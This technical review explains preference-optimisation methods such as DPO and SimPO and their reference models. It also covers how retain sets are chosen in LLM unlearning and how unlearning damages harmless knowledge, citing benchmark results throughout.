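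Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. The reference is uniform, with θ at 0. Beta is 10, and all the comparisons are between A and C. Raters usually prefer A, so DPO raises θ to 0.1. The probability of A rises from 33.3% to 36.7%, and the probability of B, the best response, falls to 30.1%. The average reward drops from 2 to about 1.97, so training has made the policy worse than the reference.

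If all the comparisons are between A and B instead, θ falls to −0.05 and B becomes the most likely response, at 35.0%. RLHF with an accurate reward model reaches about the same θ regardless of which pairs are compared most often, because it optimises the average reward over all three responses.

More data would not help, since the result already holds with unlimited, noise-free comparisons. A better treatment of the reference model would not help either. A uniform reference has a margin of zero on every pair, so applying HyPO or deleting the reference would leave the loss unchanged.

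A policy with one adjustable number is an extreme case, and the proof assumes a large beta, while developers typically use a small one. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, offers some evidence that the problem also affects language models. It adds an adjustable correction to the reward of each response in the training data and penalises corrections that would alter the RLHF solution. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, before training, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 39.3% after training on the same data with AuxDPO. The extra parameters may also help for other reasons.

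### Dropping the reference model

If the reference model can hold back learning on nearly half the pairs, a natural response is to remove it. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that DPO optimises the wrong quantity, because nobody consults the reference model when the trained model writes a response. After DPO, only about half of their training pairs had the higher average log-probability per token on the chosen response. SimPO uses that average directly:

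L = −ln σ( β · (average for y_w − average for y_l) − γ )

where γ is a target by which the chosen response should win. Averaging matters because it removes the penalty on length. Suppose a chosen response of 200 tokens has a total log-probability of −200, and a rejected one of 100 tokens has −120. By total, the rejected response is ahead by 80 nats. By average, the chosen one is ahead, at −1.0 against −1.2. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model produced longer and worse text.

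ORPO drops the reference model in another way, by combining preference training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in one stage. Its loss compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses and adds an ordinary SFT term on the chosen one. *ORPO* (2024) uses odds because ratios of probabilities would suppress rejected responses too strongly in a model that has not yet adapted to the task. The SFT term, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes as the regulariser in its comparison of such methods, in effect anchors the model to the chosen responses instead of to a reference model.

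According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), removing the reference model saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, but leaves the trained model freer to drift or collapse. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's policies stayed fairly close to the starting model even without a reference, which they attribute to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models.

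SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical questions. Liu and colleagues got the opposite result in a stricter comparison, where they removed the reference from the DPO loss without adding length averaging or a target margin. The Mistral model then scored 12.84 at its best, against 16.25 with the reference, and its responses were twice as long. DPO with a well-chosen beta also beat ORPO's published score of 14.7 in a comparable setting, although ORPO had beaten an earlier DPO model with a beta of 0.1. These results are compatible if SimPO's gains come largely from the length averaging and target margin that replace the reference.

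### Updating or improving the reference model

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) proposes TR-DPO, which keeps the reference model but updates it during training. A soft update blends some of the policy's weights into the reference at every step. A hard update copies the whole policy into the reference at intervals, such as every 512 steps.

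In Yuan and colleagues' example, a hard update when the policy margin is −1 would set the reference margin to −1. The pair's weight would return from 0.119 to 0.5, giving it more influence on training again. Gorbatovski and colleagues give a related reason for updating the reference. As DPO continues, the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses often fall together, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the data. The loss surface also flattens, which makes the decline hard to reverse, and a new reference restores its curvature.

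Updating the reference model improved DPO's win rate by 8.4 points on a summarisation task and by 9.5 points on general benchmarks with Llama 3. At the same KL divergence from the original SFT model, models trained with an updated reference also scored higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. But each update, like any reset of the reference, weakens the original model's constraint on the policy. Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit in PPO, where a slowly moving reference raised success on competition-level programming problems from 7.5% to 9.1% but barely changed a dialogue score.

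*Pre-DPO* (2025) uses a reference that has already learned from the preference data. This reference gave the best AlpacaEval 2 results for the same amount of computation. It also worked better on the half of the data it had trained on than on the other half, which suggests that it helps by weighting familiar pairs well. This kind of reference represents the raters' preferences as much as the old model's behaviour.

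Yuan and colleagues ran several of these methods under the same conditions. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. HyPO here is the full version, which uses both a better-aligned reference and the extra margin.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SFT only | 22.6 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 36.5 | 38.9 |
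| Llama-3-8B, SFT only | 24.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

SimPO, which drops the reference, is ahead of TR-DPO, which updates it, on Mistral and slightly behind on Llama. The table therefore doesn't show which approach is better, but both do better than keeping the reference frozen. HyPO leads, but it draws on both approaches because its reference is a model trained with SimPO.

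Results differ as much between laboratories as between methods. For the first row, Meng and colleagues, who introduced SimPO, reported 15.1 for DPO and 21.5 for SimPO. Yuan and colleagues' DPO model scored 22.6, higher than both. A new method's advantage over DPO can therefore depend heavily on how carefully researchers tuned DPO.

### Evidence on safety and opinions

Most of these experiments measure how well a model follows instructions rather than its values. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback and a GPT-4 model judges the benchmarks, so a higher score mainly shows that a model's outputs have moved closer to GPT-4's preferences. A model could gain ten points while becoming more flattering or refusing less often.

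Xu and colleagues measured safety by training Llama-2-7B on pairs that favoured safe responses and having separate models judge the results. When the starting point and reference was an SFT model trained on general instructions, 55.4% of the DPO model's responses were safe. The figure rose to 71.8% when that SFT model was first fine-tuned further on safe responses. PPO reached 99.5% with the first SFT model and 99.6% with the second, so the choice of SFT model affected DPO far more than PPO.

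The choice of preference pairs mattered at least as much as the reference model. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised DPO's safety rate to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, though responses became less helpful. Repeating DPO with the latest model as the reference raised the rate to 99.9% by the third round, but each round also used newly generated responses, which could explain the gain.

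Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) show in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that DPO can weaken a behaviour even when the reference model has it. They trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. Each version then received the same SFT and the same DPO on UltraFeedback, with its own SFT model as the reference. One version finished pretraining on ordinary web text, and another on text about harmful requests and how to improve unsafe answers. After SFT, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then cut the first version's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the second's by 24.0.

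Both reference models refused far more often than the policies trained against them, probably because UltraFeedback mostly concerns general helpfulness and DPO uses the reference only on the pairs in its data. The gap of 8.2 points may mean that two references can look interchangeable in tests and still lead to different results. But the gap may instead come from the starting weights, since the starting model in each version was also the reference.

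None of this safety work replaces only the reference model, as Liu and colleagues did in their experiment. Nobody appears to have made that change alone and then asked the trained model about moral or political questions.

A smaller case shows that the DPO loss can improve without making a model's responses safer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a Portuguese language model refuse harmful requests with DPO. In one, training accuracy reached almost 100% and the reward margin, β · (Δ − Δ_ref), reached 1.0, but the model's own responses did not change, even to prompts from the training data. The project attributes this to a small dataset and a strong existing tendency to comply. The loss allows this outcome. If β were 0.1, a reward margin of 1.0 would mean that the log-probability of refusals relative to compliant answers had risen by 10 nats, and a model that had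 favoured compliance by 15 nats would still favour it by 5.

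## How retain sets for unlearning are chosen

Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned from certain data, called the forget set. The ideal result is a model retrained without that data, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). Retraining a large model after every removal request would cost too much, so developers adjust the existing model and use a retain set to limit what else changes.

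Strictly defined, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set. A language model's training data can run to trillions of tokens, and the developer may no longer have it, so in practice the retain set is a sample of a few dozen to a few thousand examples. Someone has to decide what kind of text to sample, and training directly protects only the examples in that sample.

### Retain losses in four methods

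Each of these methods minimises a forget loss plus λ times a retain loss. Below, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, and the averages are over questions x with answers y.

*Gradient difference* makes the answers in the forget set less likely and those in the retain set more likely:

L = forget-set average of ln π(y | x) − λ · retain-set average of ln π(y | x)

The forget loss has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the probability of an answer that the model no longer gives. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) did not test unlearning without a retain loss because it makes the model collapse.

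A *KL term on retain data* replaces the retain loss with

λ · retain-set average of KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

Gradient difference trains the model toward the answers in the retain set, while the KL term trains it to match the original model's output probabilities. If the original model gives the listed answer 70% of the time, gradient difference keeps pushing that probability toward 100%, but the KL term is lowest when it stays at 70%. The KL term therefore also preserves the original model's mistakes.

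*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) adapts the DPO loss by keeping only the rejected response:

L = (2/β) · forget-set average of ln( 1 + (π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))^β ) + λ · L_r

Here L_r can be either of the retain losses above. The weight on each forget example is 2 · σ(β · ln(π/π₀)), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With a β of 0.1, the weight is 0.013 once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats, whereas under gradient difference it would still be 1. The comparison with the original model therefore limits how strongly forget examples affect training, while the retain set limits damage outside the forget set.

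*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on activations instead of answers. If h is the activation at a chosen layer for one token, h₀ is the original model's activation for the same token, u is a fixed random direction and c is a number that sets its size, then

L = forget-set average of ‖h − c · u‖² + λ · retain-set average of ‖h − h₀‖²

The forget loss moves activations on hazardous text toward a meaningless target, which later layers cannot use. The retain loss keeps activations on retain text at their original values.

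The method in *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a retain loss of the same form as RMU's. When they removed that loss, accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, fell from 56.6% to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### What a retain loss leaves unprotected

A small linear model shows why the choice of examples matters. Suppose the model has four weights, one each for general English, everyday facts, virology and techniques for altering viruses, and all start at 1. Each question uses some of these weights, and the model's score on a question is the sum of the weights it uses. A higher score means the model is more likely to answer correctly.

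Suppose a model has four weights, one each for English, everyday facts, virology and altering viruses, and its score on an example is the sum of the weights that example uses. A developer wants to lower the score on a dangerous question, which uses English, virology and altering viruses, from 3 to 0. The retain set contains an English sentence and an everyday fact. The gradient of each score has a 1 for every weight the example uses and a 0 for the others, so an update *orthogonal* to the retain examples' gradients leaves their scores unchanged. Here, such an update cannot change the weights for English or everyday facts. The smallest one that brings the dangerous score to 0 lowers the weights for virology and altering viruses by 1.5 each.

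| Question | Weights used | Original score | After unlearning | After unlearning, with the vaccine question in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English sentence | English | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyday fact | English, everyday facts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous question | English, virology, altering viruses | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| How vaccines work | English, virology | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| How gene therapy works | English, altering viruses | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

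The model has kept both retain examples but lost most of two harmless skills. The gradients for those skills lie outside the *span* of the retain gradients, meaning that no combination of the retain gradients can produce them. Adding a thousand more everyday facts to the retain set would not help, because those facts use weights that the set already protects.

Adding the vaccine question to the retain set protects virology, but unlearning then changes only the last weight, and the score for gene therapy drops to −1. Adding the gene therapy question as well would make the dangerous question impossible to forget, because the dangerous question's gradient is the sum of those two questions' gradients minus that of the English sentence. The choice of retain set therefore determines which harmless knowledge unlearning damages, and sometimes whether unlearning is possible.

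In a real model, a small update changes an example's loss by roughly the product of the update and that example's gradient, so the same reasoning applies approximately. A retain loss usually discourages damage without forbidding it, although *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) cites several methods that project updates away from directions important to retain data. It also reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 directions in which activations varied most on hazardous biology text accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless biology text. Many of these directions corresponded to common English words or general terms such as "virus", while the weaker ones were more specific to the hazardous material.

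### TOFU, WMDP and the customary retain sets

TOFU's retain set, the fictional authors outside the forget set, follows from the definition of unlearning. All the relevant knowledge comes from a known dataset, so researchers can train a comparison model on the remaining data. However, the retain set leaves out everything the model learned in pretraining. Bushipaka and colleagues add that TOFU lacks facts directly connected to the authors to be forgotten, such as facts about their birth cities.

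The code for TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, uses no more retain examples than forget examples in each pass through the data. Over five passes, training on the largest forget set, which has 400 questions, can use at most 2,000 of the 3,600 retain questions. Training on the smallest, which has 40 questions, can use at most 200 of 3,960. The retain set that influences the model can therefore be much smaller than the one the benchmark provides.

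WMDP tests hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions. Developers run unlearning on text about the same subjects, aiming to lower the model's score to about 25%, the score for guessing among four options. The model learned this material in pretraining, so the retain set has to be a proxy for the rest of the pretraining data. Developers often use WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Articles on unrelated subjects are unlikely to teach the model the hazardous material again, but for the same reason they may do little to preserve its knowledge of harmless biology.

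Researchers who remove a model's knowledge of a particular entity, such as a person, also use general material. *Opt-Out* (2024) mentions WikiText and TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses TriviaQA and describes it only as questions about world knowledge. That description doesn't explain why trivia should represent everything else a model knows.

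*Opt-Out* argues that general text may not separate knowledge of a person from related information, so it selects ten people closely connected to each target. Each person's Wikipedia page and the target's page must link to each other. Bushipaka and colleagues object that this rule misses one-way connections. The page on Benedetto Varchi, a historian born in Florence, links to the page on Florence, but the Florence page does not link back. The rule would therefore leave Florence out, even though forgetting Varchi's birthplace could damage what the model knows about the city.

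### Six selection rules

In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) give examples of three kinds of question that unlearning might damage. The table uses these examples to show what each rule might select if the forget set contained "When was J. K. Rowling born?"

| Rule | What it might select | Reason to use it |
|---|---|---|
| General text | A Wikipedia article about a bridge | It is easy to obtain and unlikely to teach the forgotten fact again |
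| Related entities | "What was Emma Watson's first lead role?" | Facts connected to the target may depend on the same weights |
| Same field | "On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot?" | The model may represent people in one profession similarly |
| Similar sentence structure | "When was Nelson Mandela born?" | The model may stop answering any question of that form |
| Gradient selection | The available examples whose gradients best represent the rest of the data | Gradients indicate which examples an update will affect |
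| Matched counterparts | The same prompt with an acceptable response | Only the unwanted behaviour differs between the two sets |

Matched counterparts suit behaviours better than facts. A rude reply has a polite counterpart, but a date of birth has no obvious harmless version.

### Questions with a similar structure

Chang and Lee tested whether unlearning harms a model's answers more on questions worded like those in the forget set than on questions about related people or the same field. To measure similarity in wording, they replaced names and dates with placeholders and counted the edits needed to turn one question into another. They classed questions as similar if they were at least 75% alike on this measure, and questions in the other groups were at most 40% alike.

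They then used four methods, all without a retain loss, to remove knowledge about ten famous people, and adjusted the training so that each method removed a similar amount of knowledge. Two of the methods were NPO and *gradient ascent*, which is gradient difference without its retain loss. The other two taught the model to decline to answer, one with DPO and one with ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage drop, calculated from their results, in a score that combines accuracy, wording and confidence.

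| Method | Real people: same field | Real people: related people | Real people: similar structure | TOFU: same field | TOFU: similar structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 43 | 42 | 51 | 42 | 35 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning to decline | 74 | 72 | 77 | 71 | 64 |
| DPO | 70 | 76 | 82 | 55 | 42 |

For real people, similarly structured questions lost the most performance under every method. Chang and Lee conclude that structure may matter more than subject, but in their TOFU results, similarly structured questions lost less than same-field questions under three methods and the same amount under NPO. Each TOFU group had only 34 questions, so neither pattern is certain.

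The model might also be losing dates of birth in general, rather than answers to questions with a similar structure. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" has the same wording as the Rowling question, but it also asks for the same kind of fact. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions about real people, the similar group still lost more, which fits this explanation at least as well. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* offers some independent support for the role of structure. It finds that fine-tuning on harmless text with a similar structure can restore forgotten content even when the subject is different, because the gradients are aligned.

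Chang and Lee then used each group as the retain set. The table shows the average drops across the four methods for real people. Its first row comes from the earlier experiment.

| Retain set | Retain loss | Drop: same field | Drop: related people | Drop: similar structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 57 | 58 | 66 |
| Same field | Gradient difference | 55 | 57 | 62 |
| Related people | Gradient difference | 50 | 50 | 61 |
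| Similar structure | Gradient difference | 54 | 54 | 47 |
| Same field | KL | 62 | 59 | 64 |
| Related people | KL | 60 | 62 | 67 |
| Similar structure | KL | 54 | 54 | 58 |

Questions with a similar structure were the best retain set overall. With gradient difference, they protected their own group best by a wide margin, and with the KL term, they protected all three groups best. But performance still dropped by about half or more with every retain set, and the KL term helped little or not at all on average with either of the other two sets. The results have no error bars, so differences of a few points may be chance.

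### Mixing and pairing examples

Bushipaka and colleagues compared retain sets for making Llama 3.1 8B forget 20 little-known people. The forget set had 98 questions. One retain set had 364 questions on things directly connected to those people, such as their birthplaces, and another had 1,144 questions on people in the same professions. Both also included 293 general questions.

The same-profession set preserved other knowledge better under gradient difference, NPO and DPO. But it was also more than twice as large, and training repeated the forget questions until it had used every retain question, so the two sets differed in the amount of training as well as in subject. Combining equal numbers of both kinds of retain question did not improve overall scores, although it helped with some individual people under NPO and DPO. The paper's recommendation to use a diverse retain set is sensible,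 but this experiment supports it only weakly.

They also tested how to pair forget questions with retain questions. In four passes, using one retain question per forget question removed almost nothing, while repeating the forget questions across the whole retain set worked much better. Most of this difference probably comes from the amount of training, since four passes gave 392 pairs with one-to-one pairing and 7,204 with repetition. DPO with one-to-one pairing for 100 passes, or 9,800 pairs, removed the targeted knowledge well and preserved the rest. Pairing each person's forget questions with retain questions about the same person improved DPO's forgetting by 12% over repetition with unrelated pairs, and NPO's by less.

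### Examples selected by gradient

These rules assume that the developer already has a forget set and knows what data is related to it. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* observes that removal requests usually start with an undesirable output, so the developer has to find both the forget set and the retain set. Its method, RASLIK, selects retain examples whose gradients are most nearly opposite to that output's gradient.

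Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, argue that such examples are not necessarily useful for preserving a model's abilities. In the linear example, the everyday fact differs more from the dangerous question than the vaccine question does, but it does nothing to protect virology. GRACE selects retain examples in three steps:

1. Average the gradients of the unwanted outputs to get a forget direction g_f, and set aside the training examples that match it most closely.
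2. Remove the part of each remaining example's gradient g that lies along g_f, leaving g − (g · g_f / ‖g_f‖²) · g_f.
3. Group the results into clusters and choose examples from each cluster that together approximate its average.

Clustering stops the most common kind of text from filling the whole retain set. The researchers tested GRACE on Harry Potter text mixed with general instructions, and on hazardous biology mixed with medical questions. With gradient difference on Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE averaged 0.46 for remaining knowledge, compared with 0.30 for RASLIK and 0.21 for choosing the examples least similar in meaning. With RMU, the scores were 0.265, 0.255 and 0.255 respectively. The value of careful selection therefore depends heavily on the unlearning method. The amount the model forgot differed by at most 0.012 between selection rules for any method.

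GRACE had the highest score in six of eight combinations of model and method, but several of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. GRACE selects the forget set as well as the retain set. In a test with one method, replacing only GRACE's forget set with RASLIK's lowered the scores by 0.02 and 0.03, so the retain set does not explain the whole gain.

### Matched counterparts

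Sondej and colleagues matched retain sets to forget sets as closely as they could. To remove a tendency to endorse animal abuse, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each of 371 harmful examples with as few changes as possible, such as replacing "torture" with "nurture". For sycophancy, they kept the same 250 prompts and replaced flattering responses with impartial ones. The retain loss preserves the model's ability to discuss a subject while letting the unwanted behaviour change. It also makes the replacement responses a standard for good behaviour, so whoever writes them decides how frank an impartial answer should be.

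Five existing unlearning methods achieved little lasting reduction in harmful answers, even though four of them had a retain loss and could use the closely matched retain data. The researchers measured this after fine-tuning the models on more harmful examples to simulate an attack. RepSelect's reduction was 4 to 40 times that of the best of the five. RepSelect weakens the parts of each update that the forget set shares most with other text, and the version in the main tests did not train on the retain sets.

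The experiment does not compare matched counterparts with general text, so it can't show which is the better retain set. The researchers did use general text to screen models, excluding any whose KL divergence from the original exceeded 0.01 nats on WikiText passages. In later tests, they used the retain set to decide which parts of the update to weaken. With the stronger form of weakening they now recommend, this worked better than using the forget set to decide, on the two behaviours and on facts about famous people, for all three models tested. The choice made almost no difference on WMDP, where the retain data was ordinary web text on the same subject. This may be because the other retain sets matched their forget sets more closely, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

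### Fewer examples of the same text

Some changes to the retain set have very little effect. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced questions about an entity's neighbours with Wikipedia text. The average score on neighbouring knowledge fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with gradient difference and from 0.616 to 0.603 with a KL term.

Ling and colleagues tested their method, RA², with the WikiText retain set reduced from 500 examples to 25, repeating the remaining examples to keep the total number shown to the model the same. RMU moves activations on hazardous text in a random direction, whereas RA² stores 5,000 varied activations from retain text and moves each hazardous activation toward the three most similar ones. The retain set in RA² therefore determines where hazardous activations are moved as well as which behaviour is preserved. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU questions that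 follow a hazardous question in the same prompt.

| Retain examples | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6% | 41.8% |
| 250 | 52.9% | 44.2% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 52.0% |
| 50 | 54.9% | 50.1% |
| 25 | 56.0% | 51.8% |

MMLU accuracy did not fall steadily as the number of WikiText examples was reduced, and with 25 examples it was within a point of the result with 500. This method can apparently preserve general ability with very little WikiText. Each token in a passage has its own activation, so 25 passages impose far more than 25 constraints.

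The smaller retain sets may have higher scores in the last column only because they led to weaker unlearning. The comparison can't rule this out because it omits accuracy on the hazardous questions. In another of Ling and colleagues' tests, a version that forgot less of the hazardous biology also did better on mixed prompts.

MMLU scores can also fail to reflect the effects of a weaker baseline. When Ling and colleagues cut the weight on the retain loss from 260 to 80, MMLU accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 55.3%, but accuracy after a hazardous question fell from 43.0% to 29.3%. Storing 512 activations instead of 5,000 left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged but lowered accuracy after a hazardous question from 41.8% to 37.0%.

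All five retain sets contained the same kind of text. In the linear example, a single everyday fact protects the same weights as a thousand of them, and virology is unprotected in both cases. Similarly, if 25 WikiText passages cover nearly the same directions as 500, using fewer passages should make little difference, even if both sets leave harmless biology unprotected. Testing whether the kind of text matters would require keeping the number of passages fixed, replacing some of the WikiText with harmless biology, and comparing models that had forgotten the same amount.

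## What unlearning damages outside the retain set

Large losses outside the retain set can go unnoticed when the only test is a general benchmark such as MMLU. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for such losses directly. They define a *knowledge hole* as a well-formed question whose answer is not in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

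### Searching for knowledge holes

The first search covers *adjacent knowledge*, which is harmless knowledge that shares terms or concepts with the forget set. A language model writes harmless questions about keywords from the forget examples. For an example about mixing two chemicals into a bomb, it might write a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. GPT-4o mini then discards invalid questions and any answerable from the forget set.

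Ko and colleagues applied this search to a version of Zephyr-7B from which RMU had removed hazardous biology. Of 1,000 questions, 105 passed the filter. GPT-4o mini also graded the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually meant incomplete or meaningless text. The original model never scored 1 on these questions, but the unlearned model did on 45.7% of them. Unlearning had lowered its MMLU accuracy only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

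They also tested three methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The forget set was 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and the retain set was TruthfulQA. One of the methods, LLMU, combines gradient difference with training on irrelevant answers to the forget prompts.

| Method | Adjacent questions with the lowest score | Average score on adjacent questions | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
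| RMU | 45.7% | 7.8 to 4.5 | 58.5 to 57.4 | 55.3 to 55.3 |
| LLMU | 38.5% | 7.3 to 3.5 | 53.5 to 51.2 | 56.0 to 60.7 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL retain loss | 75.2% | 7.3 to 2.3 | 53.5 to 51.6 | 56.0 to 58.1 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 31.7% | 7.3 to 3.7 | 53.5 to 53.6 | 56.0 to 57.5 |

TruthfulQA scores rose under all three methods that used TruthfulQA as the retain set. The retain set contained all 817 of the benchmark's questions, so the models were tested on questions they had trained on.

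The 45.7% figure is a rough estimate from 105 questions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 55%. The questions also come from keywords in biology papers, which most users rarely ask about. The amount of damage varies between training runs as well. The results above came from training only a small set of added weights. When Ko and colleagues instead trained all of the model's weights with LLMU, using three random seeds, about 24% of adjacent questions got the lowest score, and the average score had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

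LLMU did much of its damage near the end of training. After 600 steps, the model still gave harmful answers to two of the 50 forget prompts (4%) and got the lowest score on 0.6% of adjacent questions. By step 740, it gave no harmful answers to the forget prompts, but it got the lowest score on 38.5% of adjacent questions. A developer willing to accept the last two harmful answers could have stopped at step 600 and avoided most of this loss.

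Ko and colleagues' second search went beyond adjacent knowledge. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write questions that the unlearned model answers badly. A valid question that produced gibberish earned the maximum reward of 10, and an invalid question earned zero. They kept only questions that earned 10, then removed near-duplicates and questions that overlapped with the forget set. For RMU, this left 75 questions, and the unlearned model got the lowest score on 98.7% of them.

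The model had already answered all 75 questions with gibberish once, so the 98.7% mainly measures how consistently the failures recur and does not estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

The search does show what kinds of questions a model can fail on after unlearning. With RMU, these were mostly about viruses, vaccines and related research, including how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. Models trained with the other methods also failed on questions about cooking, folklore and everyday life. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the model trained with gradient ascent repeated the word "here".

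### Adding the holes to the retain set

One repair is to train the model on the questions it can no longer answer. Ko and colleagues first tried this on a model that had already been through LLMU unlearning. Ordinary training on those questions eliminated the lowest scores on adjacent questions, but it raised the rate of harmful answers to the forget prompts from zero to 10%. Training with a KL loss also eliminated the lowest scores, but it raised the rate of harmful answers to 90%.

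They then added the holes to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the original model. To keep the retain set at 817 questions, they combined 600 questions from the second search, 100 adjacent questions and 117 from TruthfulQA. They searched the resulting model for new holes and put those in the next retain set, doing this for three rounds in all. Each round continued until the model gave no harmful answers to the forget prompts.

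| Model | Adjacent questions with the lowest score | Newly found questions with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLMU model | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Round 1 | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| Round 2 | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| Round 3 | 27.6% | 91.7% |

The first round helped adjacent questions outside the retain set as well as those in it. Of the 161 adjacent questions, 61 were outside the retain set, and the number of these with the lowest score fell from about 23 to one. The second round reversed the improvement. About 105 of the 161 questions then got the lowest score, so at least 44 of them must have been in the retain set. Including a question in the retain set therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will still answer it. Even in the first round, 62% of the 600 questions from the second search got the lowest score, down from 90%.

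Ko and colleagues conclude that fixing old failures causes new ones. The last column is weak evidence for this, because the search in each round targeted failures and would probably have found some even if they had become much rarer. The swings in the middle column may partly reflect variation between runs, since there was only one run per round. The new retain sets also dropped 700 TruthfulQA questions, so the experiment tests replacing most of a retain set rather than enlarging it. The experiment used LLMU, and the results might differ with RMU.

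### Damage at increasing distances

Knowledge holes are individual questions. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure how damage changes with distance from the knowledge that unlearning targets. They build the test in four steps:

1. A language model assigns a Wikipedia-style topic to each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, which gives 584 topics.
2. A search system finds the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic.
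3. A language model extracts facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions about them, for a total of 352,961 different questions.
4. The original and unlearned models answer the questions, and the researchers average the loss of accuracy at each distance.

The main distance measure is the *cosine similarity* between two articles' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and smaller when they diverge. The researchers also use an article's rank among the 1,000 neighbours. These are some neighbours of influenza B virus:

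| Approximate rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Influenza A virus, pandemic H1N1/09 virus |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | European Sky Shield Initiative, lists of films |

Rank depends on how many articles Wikipedia has about a subject, so an article ranked 400th for influenza may still be closely related, while one ranked 50th for a small ethnic group may not be. Words with several meanings also cause errors. For example, the nearest neighbour of the herbicide Agent Orange is an album of the same name. Still, people mostly agree with the broad ordering. When paid workers chose between a very close topic and a distant one, they picked the closer one 85% to 97% of the time.

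Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every method lowered accuracy most on topics near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered on more distant topics. The recovery was smooth for ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the targeted knowledge. Gradient difference and TAR, which trains a model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge, caused steep losses at all distances. All eight methods lowered accuracy somewhat even on distant topics, although earlier tests of the same models on MMLU had found little loss.

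The shape of the damage seems to depend more on the method than on the base model. ELM produced nearly identical curves on Llama, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and the much larger Yi-34B. RMU's curves also matched, but only on Llama and Zephyr, and the researchers tested the other six methods on only one model. The damage also depends on when unlearning stops, because RMU's accuracy declined steadily during unlearning, while ELM's dropped early and then partly recovered.

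The damage is also uneven close to the target. Accuracy fell much further on the WMDP questions than on questions about the nearest Wikipedia articles. Rinberg and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. Another possible reason is that WMDP tests expert knowledge, while the new questions test encyclopaedia facts, which a model may have learned more robustly. If their interpretation is right, a low WMDP score can overstate how much dangerous knowledge the methods removed, even as they damage harmless knowledge further from the target.

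Another weakness of the curves is that the correct option is C for 44.1% of the questions and D for only 8.1%, so a badly damaged model that always picked the same letter could score anywhere between those figures, depending on the letter. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance does not affect comparisons because both models answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning does not change which letter a model tends to pick when it doesn't know the answer.

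### Questions that mix forgotten and retained knowledge

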